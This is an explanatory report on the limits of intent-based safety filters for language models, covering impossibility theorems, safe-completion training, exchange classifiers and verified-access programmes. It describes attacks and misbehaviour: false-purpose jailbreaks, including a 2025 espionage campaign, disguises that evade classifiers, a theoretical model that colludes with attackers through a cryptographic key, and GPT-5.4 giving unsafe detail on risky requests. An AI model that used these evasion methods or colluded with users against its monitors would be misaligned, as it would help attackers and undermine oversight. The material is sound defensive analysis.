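| Malicious requests caught | 80 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| Honest requests flagged | 999 of 99,900 | 999 of 99,900 |
| Precision | 80/1,079 = 7.4% | 5/1,004 = 0.5% |
| Detection rate minus false-alarm rate | 0.79 | 0.04 |

Precision is poor even before attackers adapt to the filter, because malicious requests are rare. For half of its flags to be correct while it still catches 80 malicious requests, the filter would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.08%.

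Stricter settings can't make up for the disguise, because they also flag more honest requests. At a distance of 0.04, a filter that catches 80% of malicious requests must flag at least 76% of honest ones, or about 76,000 requests. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) derives a matching limit on ROC-AUC, which can't exceed ½ + TV − TV²/2. Here that limit is 0.54, barely better than guessing. The paper also notes that an adversary can reduce the distance by imitating the other group, as a user does by giving a false purpose.

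### Why a disguise has a cost

The 0.04 in this example measures only how suspicious the prompts look. The full texts may differ much more, because a malicious user still needs the harmful answer, while most honest users want something else.

The inequality also limits how well a disguise can work. Let s be the share of malicious requests that obtain an answer useful for the harmful purpose, and h the share of honest requests that obtain such an answer. The model's answer depends on the prompt and on chance, not on who sent the prompt, so the gap between s and h can't exceed the distance between the full prompt distributions:

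s ≤ h + TV(M, B)

If 0.1% of honest requests get a dangerous answer, and malicious users reduce the full distance to 0.04, at most 4.1% of their requests can succeed. To do better, they have to send prompts that lead to dangerous answers more often than honest users' prompts do, and a filter can in principle detect that difference.

A filter that reads only prompts has to predict the model's answer and may predict badly, whereas an output filter can read it. The answer shows what the prompt obtained, though it contains no further evidence about who is asking. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) expect output filters to be easier to design because they have more information.

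Companies differ on whether their filters use the model's answer as well as the prompt. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, a research digest, describes an Anthropic classifier that judges the prompt and answer together and a Google DeepMind monitor that reads only prompts. The two filters cover different dangers, so their results don't show how much reading the answer helps.

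Dual-use requests remain a problem even for a perfect output check. Suppose malicious users send only prompts that honest users also send when they need the dangerous answer. With h at 0.1%, blocking every such answer stops all 100 malicious requests and about 100 honest ones, including those from teachers who really are locked out of their laptops. Precision rises to 50% without the filter judging anyone's intent. The developer can refuse both groups, help both, or give both a safe completion.

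### Rules that no algorithm can enforce perfectly

The total variation bound concerns users whose prompts look alike. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) ask whether a filter can always recognise forbidden content, even if no user lies about their purpose. They call a rule semantic if it concerns what a text means or does, such as a ban on instructions for illegal acts. A ban on a list of words is syntactic, because a filter can enforce it by matching patterns.

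The first result from Glukhov and colleagues covers answers that contain programs. It applies Rice's theorem, from 1953, which shows that if a rule permits some program behaviours and forbids others, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour is permitted. They acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply in practice, because real computers have finite memory and real prompts and answers have a maximum length.

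Their second result does cover answers of limited length, under these assumptions:

- The model can apply any reversible rewriting to its answer that the user specifies.
- A forbidden text stays forbidden after rewriting if the recipient can reverse the change.
- The filter sees only the answer and doesn't know which changes the recipient can reverse.

Any harmless-looking answer could then be a forbidden one in another form, so the only consistent rules permit everything or nothing.

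Glukhov and colleagues say that the models of 2023 might not meet the first assumption but that models with tools for running code could. Today's models probably come closer. The third assumption is easier to avoid, because a guardrail can read the request along with the answer. They accept that the strict result wouldn't apply to such a guardrail. It could still face undecidable questions about programs and miss something harmful that a user assembles from permitted parts they requested separately.

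Both results are about finding hidden content, so they bear more on content-level jailbreaks than on intent manipulation.

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) show in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that if a model can produce every finite text, an error-free output filter exists exactly when some algorithm can decide which texts the rule forbids. If the rule is undecidable, meaning no such algorithm exists, every filter misclassifies infinitely many texts, and any filter that blocks all forbidden texts also blocks infinitely many permitted ones.

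A filter with infinitely many possible errors can still make them rarely in use. Amer and colleagues show that, for any fixed distribution of answers, some filter blocks every forbidden text and keeps the chance of blocking a permitted one below any chosen level above zero. The filter passes the permitted texts on a finite list that covers almost all the traffic, and blocks everything else. This proves only that such a filter exists. If the rule is undecidable, no single algorithm can build the right filter from every such list. A perfect filter also exists for answers up to any fixed length, but the proof gives no general way to find that one either.

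Attackers, however, choose the cases that a filter gets wrong. Amer and colleagues put the expected loss per request at no less than

α × σ × λ

where α is the share of requests that come from attackers, σ is the chance that an attacker gets a forbidden answer past the filter, and λ is the smallest loss such an answer causes. In the example with 100,000 requests, α is 0.001. If the model answers whatever the filter allows, σ rises from 0.20 to 0.95 when the malicious users adapt, and the minimum loss grows almost fivefold. The filter's error rate over all requests only rises from 1.02% to 1.09%. A developer who watched that average would hardly notice the change.

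A monitor can enforce some rules about actions exactly. If everything an AI system does must pass through the monitor, it can block every action on a fixed list. For example, a school could stop an AI assistant from copying files out of the exam folder without working out why anyone asked. But this only works when the school can name the forbidden action in advance and doesn't need the assistant to make exceptions for good reasons.

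### Filters with less computing power than the model

Guard models usually have to use much less computation than the models they protect. Ball and colleagues prove that this can seriously limit them. Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic tool for hiding a message until someone has done a set amount of computation. These puzzles are quick to create but slow to solve.

The main theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist and that the filter runs significantly faster than the model and can't inspect the model's internals. Under these assumptions, for any varied source of innocent prompts, there is some model and some source of harmful prompts for it that the filter can't distinguish from the innocent ones. A filter with enough time could separate them. So a fast filter may fail to separate harmful prompts from innocent ones even when the total variation distance between the two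 sources is large.

The theorem doesn't cover every model, because Ball and colleagues prove it using one they constructed, and they concede that its behaviour may be contrived. They argue that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until criminals exploited them, and cite a 2016 theft of over $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain. The theft relied on a flaw that had seemed like a theoretical edge case. One case doesn't show how likely this is for language models, but it is a reasonable warning against treating a small guard model as a guarantee.

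A stronger result assumes that the model cooperates with malicious users through a secret or public cryptographic key. Under that assumption, a prompt filter can fail even if it has more computing time than the model, as long as it has no efficient way to break the cryptography. Another proof establishes a limit on filters that rewrite prompts, as IntentionReasoner does, but it covers only edits that a hidden watermark in the text would survive.

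For output filters, the theorem shows that, given any model, one can construct a second model with a similar running time and a standard by which its answers are harmful. No efficient filter can tell these answers from the first model's, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. The result is weaker than it may sound, because the standard of harm is constructed as part of the proof and neither the filter nor the model can consult it.

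Ball and colleagues note that output filtering is trivial when the harm in an answer is easy to recognise. Their theorem therefore has little bearing on a filter for burglary instructions. It is more relevant to answers whose consequences are hard to see, such as a complex business plan that subtly excludes certain kinds of customer.

Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside the model can't make it safe, and that an AI system's intelligence can't be separated from its judgement. Their theorems support this as a claim about guarantees for arbitrary models, but not as a forecast of how guard models will perform in ordinary use, because the theorems don't include error rates for any existing system.

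Some intent-based designs also fall outside the proof's assumptions. Intention Analysis and Intent-FT have the protected model infer the intent itself, and HERALD reads the model's hidden states. The proof that filters can fail therefore doesn't cover these designs, but that doesn't show that they work. The total variation bound still applies to all of them, because everything they examine comes from the text.

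### Context the model cannot see

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, reach a similar conclusion without mathematics. They argue that whether a use is harmful usually depends on facts outside the conversation, and that a malicious user can leave those facts out. A model therefore can't reliably decide whether to help, so it will miss some misuse and refuse some harmless requests.

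Their main example is phishing. An email that mentions an urgent deadline and asks the reader to open a link could be ordinary office mail. The harm comes from the linked page, which the model has no access to, so a model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. They make the same point about homework, since a model has no information about whether a task is part of a student's assignment.

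Narayanan and Kapoor describe cases where the distance in the bound is zero or close to it. Their argument is convincing for those cases, but their examples don't show how common such requests are, which has to be measured. A guardrail can stop some malicious users without outside information, because they state their purpose or ask for something that few honest people need.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow for exceptions such as child sexual abuse material, which is harmful however it is used. They first listed intimate images made without consent as another exception, then withdrew it because a model can't determine whether the person shown has consented. They still think refusing to make any nude images is a worthwhile trade-off, unlike refusing to write emails. Without context, a safeguard inside the model has to treat honest and malicious users alike, but that is acceptable when honest users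 lose little.

*AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen, 2024) objects to the blanket claim on similar grounds. Cullen argues that some safeguards make sense in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that developers have to judge case by case. The disagreement is smaller than the titles suggest, because Narayanan and Kapoor also say that training models to refuse isn't useless.

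*Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026) goes further and argues for hard limits on what a model will do, whatever the context and even under attack. These limits don't depend on inferring a user's purpose. But the paper lists the dual-use nature of knowledge as an open challenge, and it recommends several layers of control because each can fail alone. Narayanan and Kapoor had already raised the dual-use problem in biology. They thought the only way to ensure that a model never helps bioterrorists was to have it refuse all bioengineering requests. They also argued that dangerous biological information was readily available online. That second argument dates from 2024 and is a weak guide to what current models add to the information already available, but the first doesn't depend on it.

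Narayanan and Kapoor recommend defences outside the model, at the point of harm, such as email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses. They also argue that a company can judge an account with hundreds of queries more easily than a single query. Chakraborty and colleagues' results help explain why, because they show that if two distributions differ at all, the distance between independent samples from them approaches 1 as the samples grow.

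Malicious users who have adapted send suspicious prompts 5% of the time, compared with 1% for honest users. Suppose the company reviews 50 independent messages from each account and flags accounts with at least two suspicious ones. It catches 72% of malicious accounts and flags 9% of honest ones, so the difference between the two rates rises from 0.04 for a single message to 0.63. But if one account in 1,000 is malicious, fewer than 1% of the flagged accounts will be malicious, and someone still has to examine them all. The review also comes after the model has answered, and it won't help much against a user who needs only one harmful answer.

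A company can also collect context before the model answers. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) argues that users can easily fabricate context that a safety system infers from their text, and proposes checks on the users themselves, such as proof of institutional affiliation. Suppose 90% of the teachers who send the locked-laptop message have accounts verified by their schools, and 2% of the lying students have obtained such an account. Blocking the message from unverified accounts stops 98% of the lying students and 10% of the teachers. The difference between these two rates is 0.88, compared with zero when the filter uses only the text.

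The title is still an overstatement. Verification establishes who a user is, which is only indirect evidence of what they want. For example, a verified teacher who planned to sell the exam paper would pass the check.

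## What developers of deployed systems have done about false intent

Companies that run language models respond to users who lie about their purpose mainly by restricting what the answer contains, checking the answer while the model writes it, or asking users to prove who they are.

### False purposes in real misuse

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a cyber espionage operation that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the operators got its model Claude to help by claiming that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were using it for defensive testing. They targeted roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful. Their sustained activity eventually led to their detection.

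So a false professional purpose has worked outside the laboratory, at least for a while. Readers can't work out from case reports how often it works. That would require the number of users who gave a false purpose and the number of those who got harmful help, and the reports cover only the users in the second group whom the company caught and chose to write about. Suppose a company publishes all 20 cases it caught. If it caught half of the successful liars, there were 40 of them, and if it caught 2%, there were 1,000. The reports also leave out the honest security testers who made the same claim, so readers can't judge from them how suspicious the claim is.

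A later collection, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel ones and warns that they "aren't typical misuse".

Larger counts have a similar problem. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity over a year. They included only accounts with enough detail to classify the attack techniques. The share they rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. They attribute the rise mainly to changes in attackers' behaviour but say better detection may have contributed. Even if attackers hadn't changed, the share would have risen by about as much if riskier accounts had become two and a half times as likely to enter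 the dataset. They also sorted accounts by technique and risk, so the results don't show how many users had claimed an innocent purpose.

### Judging the answer instead of the user

In August 2025, OpenAI described a training method that relies much less on guessing the user's purpose. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain that OpenAI previously trained its models to comply or refuse depending on the user's apparent intent. They give two prompts that ask for the same technical details about igniting a material used in fireworks. OpenAI's o3 model answered the neutrally worded prompt in full and refused the one that sounded more suspicious.

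Safe-completion training, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, starts with supervised examples. A model receives OpenAI's written policy for the relevant kind of harm and chooses one of three responses: a direct answer, high-level guidance without operational detail, or a refusal that offers alternatives. The model in training then learns to produce the same reasoning and answer without being given the policy.

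Reinforcement learning follows, with the reward

r = h × s

Here s, from 0 to 1, measures how well the answer keeps to the policy. A serious violation scores 0 and a borderline one scores somewhere in between. The other term, h, also runs from 0 to 1 and measures helpfulness, which can be direct (doing the task) or indirect (explaining a refusal well or suggesting a safe alternative). With invented scores, three replies to the teacher who says she is locked out of her laptop might compare like this:

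| Reply | Helpfulness h | Safety s | Reward r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions for getting past the login | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| A bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| How to regain access through the school's IT office | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |

The third reply scores highest whether or not she is really a teacher, so the model has less need to find out. Intent still matters, though. The models that assign the two scores are given the prompt as well as the answer, so a convincing story could affect the scores. And if a user states a harmful purpose, OpenAI's policy requires a refusal even when the information is otherwise allowed. A user who hides that purpose avoids the refusal, but should get only what the policy allows everyone.

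### What safe-completion training changed

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, with four answers per prompt. A reasoning model graded each answer as safe or unsafe, and rated the safe ones from 1 to 4 for helpfulness. It also classified the prompts as benign, dual-use or malicious.

The controlled experiment compared two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. A second experiment compared GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, with o3. These models also differ in design, training data and general ability.

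| Apparent intent | Controlled pair, safety | Controlled pair, helpfulness of safe answers | GPT-5 against o3, safety | GPT-5 against o3, helpfulness of safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Similar | Small gain | Higher | Higher |
| Dual-use | Higher | Small gain | 9 points higher | Higher |
| Malicious | Similar | Gain of more than 1 point | 10 points higher | Much higher |

The dual-use result is the most convincing because it appears in both comparisons. Safe-completion training probably accounts for less of GPT-5's 10-point gain on malicious prompts, since the controlled pair showed no such gain. GPT-5's greater ability may explain the gain, or the method may work better on stronger models, as Yuan and colleagues suggest.

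The large helpfulness gain on malicious prompts comes largely from how the scale is defined. A bare refusal scores 1 and a reply that only explains the risks scores 2, so a reply can gain a point by refusing more informatively, without giving any more help with the harmful task.

GPT-5's unsafe answers were also less harmful than o3's. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. In the controlled pair, safety on these prompts stayed the same and helpfulness rose by about half a point.

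Human reviewers largely agreed with the automatic grades. They judged answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour without seeing OpenAI's policy.

| Comparison | Answers judged safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training / safe completion, controlled pair | 87% / 90% | 30% / 53% |
| o3 / GPT-5 Thinking | 85% / 90% | 32% / 56% |

About one in ten answers from the newer models still looked unsafe to the reviewers. The grader also inferred intent from the prompt alone, so a user with a convincing false purpose would count as benign or dual-use. The tests also weren't adaptive.

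### When a general answer is still dangerous

Safe-completion training encourages models to give high-level guidance, which isn't always safe. In the benchmark from Uppaal and colleagues, high-level answers were about as risky as direct ones, while answers that turned the request into a safer task were much less risky. High-level answers made up 22% of all answers to dual-use prompts and, by a rough calculation from the averages across models, more than a third of the unsafe ones.

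Differing definitions may explain part of the conflict with OpenAI's results. OpenAI's policy generally permits high-level help, so a grader applying it will tend to pass such answers, whereas Uppaal and colleagues had their grader rate how severe the harm could be. The models also chose how to answer, and they may have kept to generalities on the riskiest prompts. If so, the high share of unsafe answers partly reflects the prompts.

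Still, the finding favours safe completions that switch to a safer task over those that stay on the risky topic. For the locked-out teacher, that means sending her to the IT office rather than giving a general overview of how people get past laptop logins. Safe-completion training also doesn't guarantee that a model acts on its own judgement. GPT-5.4 had such training but often gave unsafe detail on requests it could recognise as risky.

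Honest users seem to lose little when the model answers safely. When models answered both the benign and the dual-use version of a task safely, the dual-use answer scored only 0.04 lower for usefulness on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Reading the request and the answer together

Training can fail, so Anthropic also uses separate classifiers to screen its models' prompts and answers for content related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier for prompts and another for answers. Anthropic trained both on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a written account of harmful and permissible content.

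An answer can look harmless to a classifier that hasn't seen the question. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and then keeps checking the answer against it as the model writes. This works better but costs more, so their final system has two stages:

1. A probe on the protected model's hidden states scores every exchange at almost no extra cost.
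2. When the score passes a threshold, as it did for about 5.5% of traffic, a separate classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange as well. The final score gives the probe a weight of 0.55 and the classifier 0.45.

Anthropic tested each version by having people search for a single method that would get detailed answers to eight dangerous questions. A method counted as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. The table shows the amount of computation relative to the old design.

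| System | Computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities / attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 / 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 / 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 5 / 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5% | 1 / 198,000 | 0.050% |

The cost reduction is the clearest result. Cunningham and colleagues also call the final system the most robust, but a single vulnerability in 198,000 attempts is weak evidence for that. At the previous system's rate, the same number of attempts would yield 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, with a 48% chance of finding one or none. Even at the oldest system's rate, that chance would be about 12%. These calculations treat attempts as independent, although people build on what they learn from earlier ones. The testers spent an estimated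 1,736 hours on the final system, and none found a method that worked on all eight questions. Experts outside the paid testing programme did find such methods for the previous version, with substantial effort and automated tools.

Disguising requests to evade the classifiers also makes the model less accurate. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two disguises of the kind that had beaten the old design, Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. They worry about the gap between those two figures because attackers may find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

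The refusal figures also need careful reading. Cunningham and colleagues contrast the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% published for the first version in 2025, but the old design refused only 0.073% in their own comparison, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The 0.05% comes from a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in a shadow deployment, where a system's verdicts normally have no effect on users, and it includes both correct and mistaken refusals.

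The 0.05% refusal rate is also an average over all users, most of whom never ask about dangerous pathogens. At that rate, 100,000 requests produce 50 refusals. If 500 of those requests came from biologists doing legitimate work, and they received all 50 refusals, a tenth of their requests would fail. The real distribution is unknown, but Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe on its own flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

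### Asking users to prove who they are

In cybersecurity, OpenAI and Anthropic give vetted users more help than everyone else, because a blanket restriction on dangerous answers would block much of what defenders do.

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks, and later added tiers for people who could give further proof that they were defenders, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. By November 2026 the programme was called Daybreak Access. Anthropic's equivalent had a single level of access until October 6, 2026, when Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* introduced three tiers. The table gives the rules as of November.

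| Tier | Main checks | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | For individuals, proof of identity, a paid plan and a hardware security key. Organisations apply separately | Fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Further approval, with OpenAI reviewing organisations as a whole | Fewer refusals from GPT-6 Astra, and access to specialised cyber models |
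| Anthropic, Defense Access | Proof of identity or business registration, and a description of the security work | Incident response, malware analysis and checking of vulnerabilities |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations only. Evidence of expertise or accreditation, background checks and stricter account security | Authorised attacks on systems to test their defences |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations only. In-depth review together with the US government | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids |

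Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* notes that OpenAI's identity check for individuals includes a government ID. The hardware key, which existing individual members needed by October 1, guards against someone else using a verified person's account. In one case Anthropic published in September, attackers used a stolen AI service key for about three weeks. Anthropic's tiers require organisations to replace such keys at least every seven days, which could shorten this kind of misuse. From December 15, Defense Access no longer allows long-lived keys.

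Verification doesn't remove the other safeguards. OpenAI may still block a request that looks offensive or too ambiguous to answer safely. Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data in every tier, along with any request with a stated malicious purpose. It also requires most members to let it retain their data so it can look for misuse.

These checks would have made it harder for the 2025 espionage group to sustain its claim of working for a security firm, because a company can look that up. They might not have stopped the group, since a state-backed group may have access to real firms and credentials. The checks also mostly concern the applicant rather than the targets. Anthropic asks in-house red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but that is a promise about future conduct, and Anthropic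 doesn't approve each target itself.

Little public evidence shows whether any of this reduces misuse. Neither company's programme description gives figures for misuse by verified users, wrongly approved applicants or honest professionals turned away. OpenAI corrected a fault in its verification process and removed access from the affected Daybreak Blue accounts, but didn't say how many there were. It has also given government institutes in the US and UK access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, one of its specialised models, to evaluate its capabilities and safeguards, but such tests can't measure how well the identity checks select people.

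Anthropic reports finding no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models between December 2025 and August 2026. That is encouraging, but those models have other cyber safeguards, and the finding depends on what Anthropic could detect.

### What each measure knows and what it costs

| Measure | Information beyond the prompt | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|
| Safe-completion training | The content of the answer | Less detail on sensitive subjects, even for a good reason |
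| Exchange classifier | The answer as the model writes it, and the model's hidden states | Occasional refusals, possibly concentrated among scientists |
| Verified access | Identity, employer, qualifications and account security | ID documents, equipment, waiting time and less privacy |
| Monitoring of accounts | Behaviour over days or weeks | Less privacy |

The first two measures give honest users and liars the same restricted help, which reduces the damage a lie can do. They still rely on the prompt alone, so they share the limit of text-only filters and don't distinguish between the two groups. Verification and monitoring add evidence about the person, so a company can treat the two groups differently.

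Collecting that evidence takes time, and some people can't supply it. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region or approve anyone under 18, and Anthropic excludes users on its free plan. Anthropic aims to review Defense Access applications in two days and Red Team applications in two weeks, though high demand has slowed the Red Team reviews. Independent researchers can't get Red Team Access, even for legitimate work. Anthropic says that even approved members should expect some mistaken refusals.

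Both programmes are also limited to cybersecurity work. A teacher locked out of her laptop has no comparable way to prove her story to a chatbot, and she can expect a well-trained model to do no more than direct her to the IT office.
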